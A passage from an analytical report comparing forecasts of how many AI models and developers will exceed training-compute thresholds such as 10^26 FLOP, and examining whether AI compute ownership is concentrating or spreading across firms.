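| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
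| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment because progress disappoints. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and many developers train models with close to the record amount of compute.

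Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for the projected training runs. The first versions of its scenarios needed too much, so it cut the projected cost of the 2030 cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. After these cuts, the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, half the power Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. The top of the range, over 500 models, therefore deserves less weight than the bottom.

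In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. The largest run therefore accounts for about 20% of the total, close to the 16% in Kumar and Manning's method (own arithmetic).

### Why a fixed threshold covers more models every year

In Kumar and Manning's method, each factor of ten in compute below the largest run contains about 15 new models a year, regardless of that run's size. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always covers one such band, so the yearly count stays at 14 to 16. The formula also gives 7 models within half an order of magnitude of the largest run and 22 within one and a half (own arithmetic), which fall within the published median ranges of 6 to 8 and 20 to 24.

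A fixed compute threshold falls further below the largest training run every year. When that run grows 4.1-fold, the gap widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and about nine more new models exceed the threshold than the year before (own arithmetic). The running total therefore rises by more each year, but not exponentially. In the median forecasts, the total above 10^25 FLOP roughly doubles in 2025 and rises by only about 40% in 2028.

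Growth accelerates more in Epoch AI's projection. To compare both projections on the same dates, the table lists Epoch AI's start-of-year figures under the end of the previous year.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of | Kumar and Manning, median | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | not given |
| 2029 | not given | 235 |

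Epoch AI's figures imply about 78 new models a year in 2028 and 2029, while Kumar and Manning's imply 34 in 2028 (own arithmetic). The difference comes mainly from models trained with far less compute than the largest. Most notable models in Epoch AI's distribution are in this group, and by 2030 a model of 10^26 FLOP is about average, so about half of that year's 162 models would exceed that level. Kumar and Manning's method does not concentrate models in the middle of the range in this way.

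Both forecasts probably undercount models that use far less compute than the largest training runs. A model needs many citations, many users, a high training cost or a similar distinction to enter the database, and small models often have none of these. Epoch AI found at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 were notable. The undercount hardly affects the 10^26 FLOP forecasts yet, but it could by 2030.

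### How the methods did on past data

Kumar and Manning ran their method for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the database. They checked three fixed and three moving thresholds in each year, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the method's 90% intervals. They describe this as considerable evidence that the intervals will also contain future counts.

The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years it was tested on. Four of the 24 counts were zeros that the method was almost certain to get right, such as the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2020. The intervals are also wide. In 2021, 19 models were within an order of magnitude of the largest run, which is inside the predicted interval of 5 to 34 but more than twice the predicted median of 9. The median was also too low in 2022 and 2023.

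The method's 2024 estimate is a fairer test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fitting. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI had found. But they took the size of the year's largest model from the data, which removed one of the main uncertainties.

Epoch AI tested its method on years left out of the data. Its projections of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019, before GPT-3. Developers released about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024 (own arithmetic), so an error of 5 is moderate and 8.5 is fairly large. Epoch AI describes the method as fairly effective over five years.

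That test covers only part of the method. In the test, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly, but for the future it derives training compute from investment, price-performance and run length. No test of either forecast could cover the 10^26 FLOP level, because no known model had reached it by 2024.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 changes when they vary one assumption at a time. I converted their weightings into growth rates.

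| Assumption | Models above 10^26 FLOP | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 81 | 45–148 |
| Compute grows 3.7 times a year instead of 4.1 | 64 | 34–123 |
| Compute grows 4.85 times a year | 101 | 58–189 |
| All largest model shares from 5% to 50% equally likely | 68 | 39–142 |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 105 | 59–183 |
| Smaller models get more of the compute (k from 0.5 to 0.7) | 113 | 63–196 |

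The last change has an even larger effect at lower thresholds, raising the number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 165 to 359. Kumar and Manning also tested k from 0.7 to 0.9, but the printed results are identical to those for the larger training share. This is probably a copying error, because they show 46 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, while the main forecast has 23 and the still lower range of k has 19.

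The largest model share has the strongest effect on how many models are close to the largest run. The formula gives 46 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run at a 5% share, and fewer than five at 50%. The share has less effect on the number of models above a fixed threshold, because a larger share also makes the largest run bigger, which leaves more room above the threshold. In 2028 alone, 81 new models would exceed 10^26 FLOP at a 5% share, and 13 would at 50% (own arithmetic).

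Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models looks much too high. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. This affects the forecast less than one might expect, because the method starts from the training compute of released models. A constant share therefore cancels out, and only the assumed later fall to 30% affects the result.

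The assumed growth rate is a more serious reason for doubt. The world's AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If capacity keeps growing at that rate, AI work can grow 4.1 times a year only if its share of the chips rises 1.6-fold every year, which can't continue for long. If training compute instead grew 2.6 times a year from 2025, Kumar and Manning's method would give about 16 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 53 by the end of 2028 (own arithmetic). The 2028 figure is a third lower than the published median but still inside the interval.

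In Epoch AI's method, the number of models near the largest run matters most at first and hardly at all by 2030, when the largest run is far above 10^26 FLOP. The shape of the distribution and the total number of models matter throughout. Replacing the full distribution with one from a single unusual year can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect, and chip efficiency and run length have very little. An error in utilisation that would double the number of chips needed for one run therefore changes these forecasts little.

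### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The early evidence fits the forecasts fairly well. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 34 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's list had 33. The list already had 30 when their paper came out, so this is a short test. For the first half of 2025, the same list has five models with compute estimates above a tenth of Grok 3's, including Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. It has five more without numerical estimates. At that pace, a full year would give 10 to 20 models, compared with a forecast of 14 (own arithmetic).

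The comparison is unreliable for 2026 because, in November, Epoch AI's list still ended in mid-2025. At most four models have a published estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and, if the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and about 30. Taken at face value, a count of four would be far below Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38 and also below Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10.

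But the figure of four mainly reflects disclosure. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. All 35 systems with openly released parameters had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system from 2026. Costa chose the systems for an audit, so the proportions don't describe all models. Still, the missing estimates are for systems from the kind of developer most likely to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and Costa warns against treating such gaps as random. An analyst who dropped the unknown models, or assumed they resemble the known ones, would get a count that is much too low.

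The same problem affects anyone who filters the database. Epoch AI's online explorer shows only models for which it has an estimate to plot, so a closed model of unknown size doesn't appear. Epoch AI's forecast has a related ambiguity because it projects the number of notable models from those with known compute, which were 44 of 70 in 2023. If leading developers stop publishing usable details, the number of models with estimates could stagnate while the true number grows as forecast.

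The public record is too incomplete for a firm verdict on either forecast. It shows a minimum of two to four models above 10^26 FLOP but gives no useful maximum. It is just as uninformative at 10^27 FLOP, where no run is publicly established. Kumar and Manning's median forecast at that threshold is two models by the end of 2026, with an interval that includes zero.

Four or five developers have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so each would need to have produced about five models for the total to reach 24. That is easy if every named release counts, but Epoch AI counts only new training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, would count as one model if one is a further-trained version of the other. This indirect evidence suggests that the true total at the end of 2026 is more likely to be below the two medians than above them, though probably still within Kumar and Manning's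 interval.

Researchers could check the count of models above 10^25 FLOP offered in Europe against the list that the European Commission has to publish, though the list wouldn't necessarily show which of those models had passed 10^26 FLOP.

### From models to developers

Epoch AI names a forecast of developers as future work, and Kumar and Manning don't attempt one. The obvious way to get one from their results is

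developers = models ÷ models per developer

The number of models per developer changes over time, which complicates the forecast. The table shows this for Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, sorted by release date (own count).

| Date | Models | Developers | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

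In 2024, eight developers crossed the threshold for the first time. In the first half of 2025, the list gained 12 models but only one developer, Huawei. The ratio of models to developers tends to rise because the model count is a running total. If five developers each train two models a year and no one joins them, the ratio is 2 after one year and 6 after three. Dividing the 30 models they have trained by then by the first-year ratio would give 15 developers instead of five.

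The age of a compute threshold gives one way to estimate the number of developers above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Grok 3 passed that threshold in February 2025, 22 months before the end of 2026. The 10^25 threshold was about as old at the end of 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and there were then 1.9 models per developer above it. If 10^26 follows the same pattern, 24 models would come from about 13 developers.

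The figure of 13 is probably too high. Renting chips for a training run costs ten times as much at 10^26 FLOP as at 10^25, so fewer newcomers can afford one. Thirteen is also slightly more than the number of firms that appear to have enough chips. Epoch AI describes five American laboratories as the frontier of AI compute at the end of 2025.

How fast one developer can release models sets a lower limit on the number of developers. OpenAI, the most prolific on the list, released eight models above 10^25 FLOP in a little over two years, or about 3.6 a year. At that pace, 24 models by the end of 2026 would take at least four developers. The forecast of 24 models is therefore compatible with 4 to 13 developers, and the estimate of four or five from other evidence is at the bottom of that range (own arithmetic).

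*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint on AI supply chains, offers a looser check. It counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, using Epoch AI data and a much broader meaning of "frontier" than the thresholds here. It puts developer concentration at around 490 on an index that sums the squares of developers' percentage shares. If these are shares of models, at least 20 developers produced the 164 models, an average of at most eight each (own arithmetic). Five models per developer over nearly two years is well below that maximum.

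The same steps give a wider range for the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median rises by 57 models in two years, which would take at least eight active developers releasing models at OpenAI's pace. Dividing the median total of 81 models by the mid-2025 ratio of 2.8 models per developer gives 29 developers (own arithmetic). The forecast's interval of 45 to 148 models would widen the range further. The higher figures depend on newcomers crossing 10^26 FLOP as quickly as they crossed 10^25 in 2024, and neither forecast shows that they will.

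## Testing whether the field is concentrating or spreading

The number of firms able to carry out a large run depends on how fast their holdings grow and how fast the number of chips a run needs grows. Suppose holdings follow a power law, so that the number of firms with more than T chips is proportional to T^(−a), and every holding grows by the same factor each year. Then

yearly change in the count = (growth of holdings ÷ growth of threshold)^a

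If a = 1 and holdings triple each year, the number of actors above a fixed threshold also triples each year. If the threshold grows 4.5-fold each year, that number is multiplied by 3/4.5, so it falls by a third.

The exponent a describes how many smaller holders there are for each large one. A standard fit to the seven largest named chip owners at the end of 2025 gives about 0.75, and the same fit to the five large American laboratories gives about 1.3. Both fits use so few firms that either estimate could easily be off by half. The table shows how the count would change in one year if holdings tripled (own arithmetic).

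| Threshold | a = 0.75 | a = 1 | a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | × 2.3 | × 3.0 | × 4.2 |
| Rises 4.5 times a year | × 0.74 | × 0.67 | × 0.59 |
| Rises 3.2 times a year | × 0.95 | × 0.93 | × 0.91 |

In the last row, runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, and the count hardly changes. Results for a moving threshold also depend heavily on how fast holdings grow. If a = 1 and the threshold rises 4.5-fold a year, the count falls by 27% a year at the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, and by 42% at the latest rate of 2.6-fold (own arithmetic).

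### Where the simple model fails

If every firm's compute grows by the same factor, each firm's share of the total stays the same, but the number of firms with enough compute to train a frontier-scale model can still triple or fall by a third. A change in that number is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the field is concentrating or spreading.

Holdings grow at different rates, and the world's stock can grow faster than a typical holding. If the stock triples while the number of holders rises by half, the average holding only doubles. Contracts can also suddenly move chips between firms, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

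The power law is unreliable when only a few firms remain. At the end of 2025, about 12 firms could have done a 10^26 FLOP training run with a quarter of their chips, and three could have done a 10^27 FLOP run. These counts imply an exponent of 0.6, which predicts 0.75 of a firm at 10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic). The actual number was zero, because no firm had enough chips.

### Shares of the world's compute

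The share of the world's AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's newsletter gives lower figures, with the share rising from about 60% to about two thirds.

Most of this rise may already have happened. The world's stock was about 2.5 million H100e in spring 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025, so chips bought between those dates make up most of the total. For their overall share to reach 71%, the five must have bought about 72% of the new chips. If they keep buying that share of new chips, their overall share will level off at about 72% (own arithmetic).

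Missing data could also exaggerate the increase. Epoch AI's figures leave out the TPUs that Google installed before 2023, which would have made up a larger part of the stock in 2024 than in 2025. If those chips came to 0.2 million H100e, including them would raise the 2024 share from 63% to 66% (own arithmetic). The figures also leave out older Nvidia chips, which would lower the 2024 share if hyperscalers owned few of them.

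The newest data on Nvidia's customers suggest that compute is spreading. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and other customers for most of the growth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lowers the hyperscalers' combined share to 53% for that quarter, from nearly 60% earlier in 2025. But one quarter is too short to establish a trend, and Google and Amazon were also adding their own chips, which Nvidia's revenue doesn't include. The Chinese share of the stock has fallen over time to just over 5%, though this figure leaves out smuggled chips.

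Among the firms that use compute, OpenAI has the longest record. The table compares Epoch AI's year-end estimates of OpenAI's compute with all the chips sold by each date. The shares are our own calculations.

| End of | OpenAI, H100e | World, H100e sold | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 6.9 million | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 1.74 million | 20 million | 8.7% |

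OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. But in 2024 the world's compute grew more than fourfold, so by these figures OpenAI's share dipped that year. The dip may not be real, because the world total for 2023 omits older chips, and an alternative estimate based on OpenAI's spending would put its share at 7.3% at the end of 2024. Either way, the clear evidence that OpenAI's compute is growing faster than the rest of the world's covers only 2025.

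Anthropic probably grew even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 (90% interval 145,000 to 298,000), and its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 5.7 times as high. But one of these estimates is based on spending and the other on electrical power. Using spending for both years gives growth of about 3.5-fold. The two companies' combined share of the chips in operation rose from about 12% to 18% in 2025. The gap between them narrowed from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5 (own arithmetic).

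### Two laboratories and the rest of the world

Josh You's projection for Epoch AI, in which OpenAI and Anthropic reach about 80% of the world's compute within five years, compounds their fourfold growth against the world's threefold growth. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

The table adds what this would mean for everyone else (own arithmetic).

| Year | The two laboratories' share | Their share of the year's new chips | Growth of all other holdings |
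|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | × 2.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | × 2.6 |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | × 2.4 |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | × 2.1 |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | × 1.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take a much larger share of each year's new chips than they do now. In 2025 they took about 21% of the chips that came into operation, by this report's own calculation. By the fifth year they would need nearly all of that year's new chips, including those that Google and Meta want for search, advertising and their own models. According to You, long-term contracts already cover much of the remaining compute, though a laboratory can buy out another user.

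The date is sensitive to both growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the two laboratories reach 80% in about three years. If it grows 3.3-fold, they take seven. OpenAI's plans suggest a slower rise. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and You takes 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean its power grows 2.5-fold a year. With chips getting about 1.34 times more efficient each year, its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. If the world's compute tripled every year, two laboratories growing at that rate would need about 12 years to reach 80% (own arithmetic).

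Other evidence supports faster growth, at least for 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. In You's view, that would again mean about fourfold growth in their compute. Hyperscalers were raising capital spending by about 70% a year, which he expects to keep growth in the world's compute near threefold.

Once chip production limits the laboratories' growth, the largest training runs would probably grow more slowly, but You doesn't expect progress to stop. Even with flat spending, the stock of compute keeps growing for years, chips improve, and developers can train new models with what they have.

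In the growth-rate model, slower growth of the largest runs would stop the count from falling, since the threshold would no longer grow faster than actors' holdings. Several firms could also stay near the frontier even if two laboratories held 80% of the world's compute. If those two had 40% each, the remaining 20% could support up to five firms with 4% each, a tenth of either leader's share (own arithmetic). A count of actors within a factor of ten of the largest could then be as high as seven.

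### Cost, entry and exit

The cost of a leading training run has risen much faster than most companies' budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reports of up to $100 million for GPT-4. At the October 2026 price of renting an H100, a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $960 million and a run of GPT-4's size about $40 million (own arithmetic). It has become cheaper to match an earlier record, but setting a new one costs roughly ten times as much as it did in 2022.

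Even a fixed amount of compute doesn't get cheaper every year. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026 (own arithmetic), which raised the cost of any given run on those chips by the same percentage.

The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has grown 1.9-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown slightly more slowly, at 1.7-fold a year. With a = 1, the number of firms that can afford the leading machine would fall by about 11% a year if every budget grew at the hyperscalers' rate, and by almost half each year if budgets stayed flat (own arithmetic). Renting reduces this effect because a developer pays only for the time it uses.

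Few companies have stayed near the top throughout. By the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. Inflection then dropped out, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI joined the leading group. Of the 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, seven or eight have probably not reached 10^26 (own count). They may still be in the field, but they have not kept pace with the largest runs.

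Oracle is the clearest new entrant among the large owners. Its capital spending rose from about $7 billion in 2023 to $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Oracle is one of the five hyperscalers, so its growth increases the group's share, and part of the apparent concentration is one company catching up with four larger ones.

SpaceX still owns one of the largest compute fleets, but it rents much of it to Anthropic and Google. It also agreed to share Colossus with the coding company Cursor so they could develop models together, and it later bought Cursor. Cursor thus gained access to frontier-scale compute, but a count of actors would not list it separately.

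### Evidence of spreading

The number of developers above each fixed compute threshold has grown. At 10^25 FLOP, it rose from 3 at the end of 2023 to 11 a year later and perhaps 15 in late 2026. At 10^26 FLOP, it rose from none or one at the start of 2025 to four or five. These are running totals, which cannot fall, so the speed of the increase is more informative than its direction.

The number of developers has grown far more slowly than the growth-rate model predicts. The world's stock of AI compute will probably grow nearly eightfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026. With a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the model predicts that the number of developers would rise from 11 to about 85 if a = 1, or to about 50 if a = 0.75 (own arithmetic). It may be roughly right about how many firms could train an AI model of this size, but it overestimates how many have done so, because most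 companies with enough chips use them for other purposes and have no team to run the training.

They also have less reason to train a large model when they can download an open-weight one. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were "not too far behind in quality" in May 2026. They had fallen further behind in training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used about three quarters as much compute as the largest training run known at the time. It used about a twelfth as much as Grok 3, which later set the record (own arithmetic). If models trained with far less compute can offer users similar quality, the gap in training compute could widen without widening the gap in the quality of models people can use.

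Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters lets other people avoid the cost of training it. The release doesn't enable them to train the next one. A state or company with only an open-weight model depends on another developer to keep releasing models, so it counts among those with access to advanced AI but not among those able to carry out a large training run.

The compute needed for a given capability has also fallen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to hardware performance per dollar, which doubled about every two years, and better algorithms, which halved the compute needed about every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years (own arithmetic), which is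 close to the 200-fold fall in the classifier's cost.

Better algorithms let more firms reach the performance that once required 10^26 FLOP, but they don't change how many can carry out a run of that size, because the threshold is a number of operations. With a = 1 and constant budgets, the number of firms able to reach a fixed performance would grow 3.6-fold a year (own arithmetic). Improvements that the leader also uses would not increase the number able to match the latest record.

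### Who gains when training becomes more efficient

Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). The access effect lets small developers reach performance that only large ones could reach before, and the performance effect moves large developers ahead again.

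In the paper's example, a new capability requires a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches it first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest investor has capabilities that neither of the others has. Access spreads continuously, but the order in which developers reach each new capability doesn't change.

This basic version assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others have, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Companies that design their own chips may also pay less for compute than their customers do.

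Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the long run. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and use a published formula for how it falls with training compute C:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above that floor (own arithmetic). The comparison is between two developers that each start with a budget of $1,000. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. The small developer's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows by a factor of 3.57 a year. The table gives the results under these assumptions (own arithmetic).

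| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Years by which the small developer trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 14 |

The gap in loss is largest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends far more. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money alone can't sustain a large advantage. With an older formula in which returns diminish more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to start shrinking.

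The time the small developer needs to reach the leader's current loss, shown in the last column, grows by more than 11 months every year. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A leader that keeps raising its spending gets further ahead in time, as Pilz and colleagues expect, while the difference in loss narrows, as Gundlach and colleagues expect. Pilz and colleagues also accept that quickly diminishing returns would reduce the leaders' advantage.

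Secret methods widen the gap without changing this pattern. If the small developer's algorithms improved by a factor of 2.0 a year instead of 2.8, the gap after ten years would be 0.16 instead of 0.09, but still shrinking (own arithmetic). The formula has a floor, so any two developers that keep improving will converge in loss. The importance of the remaining gap depends on whether small differences in loss near the floor matter much in use.

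Gundlach and colleagues argue that they don't, partly because it takes more text to tell two similar models apart. Their formula implies that an ideal observer who accepts a 5% chance of error needs about 13 tokens to identify the better model when the gap is 0.20, and about 80 when it is 0.03 (own arithmetic). Eighty tokens is a short paragraph, so an ideal observer could still distinguish the models easily, though a human reader would need much more text.

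Small differences between models matter more in long tasks. If a model must get each of p steps right, its chance of success is its chance on one step raised to the power p. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets 90% right completes it 12% of the time (own arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as p rises from one to five. Competition has a similar effect. In trading or litigation, a slightly better model may win most of the time, and both papers treat such cases as exceptions to convergence.

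Gundlach and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether the field is concentrating or spreading. They compared the best model in a fixed price range, $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, with the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap narrowed substantially. This shows that users can buy good models cheaply, but it doesn't show that small developers can train them, because a cheap model may come from a company with an enormous budget. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the results were inconclusive, though the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

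Their model also assumes that developers train on a fixed body of human text, and they say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Leading developers now rely heavily on both. The account by Pilz and colleagues therefore fits the evidence better on how many firms can train at the frontier, though Gundlach and colleagues have the stronger case on how many people have access to a good model.

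### How measures of concentration disagree

Analysts can measure concentration by the combined share of the largest few firms, by the number of firms above a threshold, or by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one firm has everything and 1,000 when ten firms have equal shares.

Epoch AI's estimates of who buys Nvidia's data-centre products show how these measures can disagree. Microsoft's share was 21% in both 2024 and 2025. Meta's rose from 11% to 13%, Amazon's and Google's each rose from 8% to 9%, and Oracle's rose from about 5% to between 7% and 8%. Nvidia's total sales, measured in H100e, nearly tripled. The table treats shares of revenue as shares of chips and uses 7.5% for Oracle in 2025 (own arithmetic).

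| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest buyer | 21% | 21% | None |
| Share of the five hyperscalers | 53% | 60% | Concentrating |
| Herfindahl index, all buyers | 715 | 828 | Concentrating |
| Herfindahl index, among the five only | 2,545 | 2,340 | Spreading |
| Hyperscalers buying more than a tenth of Nvidia's 2024 volume | 2 | 5 | Spreading |
| The same, with the threshold 4.5 times higher in 2025 | 2 | 1 | Concentrating |
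| Hyperscalers buying at least half as much as the largest | 2 | 2 | None |

The five increased their combined share of the market. Four of them also gained on Microsoft, which made shares within the group more equal. As in the growth-rate model, the number of actors above the threshold depends on how the threshold compares with the growth in sales.

Epoch AI adjusted several of these shares by a point or two to match Nvidia's statements, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about the market. The 2025 shares also leave out Epoch AI's downward adjustment for the final quarter. The Herfindahl index for all buyers is calculated as if every other customer were very small. If the rest of the market were made up of firms as large as Oracle, the index would be about 940 in 2024 and 1,120 in 2025. The ranges between these two assumptions overlap across the two years, so the index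 could have risen or fallen (own arithmetic).

The index depends more on whether it covers owners or users than on the year. For chip owners, it was about 1,260 at the end of 2025, based on Network World's figures for the hyperscalers and Epoch AI's for CoreWeave and xAI. For the five laboratories as users, it was about 325 (own arithmetic). The user figure is a minimum because Epoch AI's data leave out Chinese laboratories and large uses such as Meta's advertising systems.

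The indexes for owners and users can also move separately. If Anthropic's planned TPU purchase came to 1 million H100e that Google would otherwise have owned, the index for owners would fall from about 1,260 to 1,060 (own arithmetic). The index for users would stay the same if Anthropic would otherwise have rented those chips.
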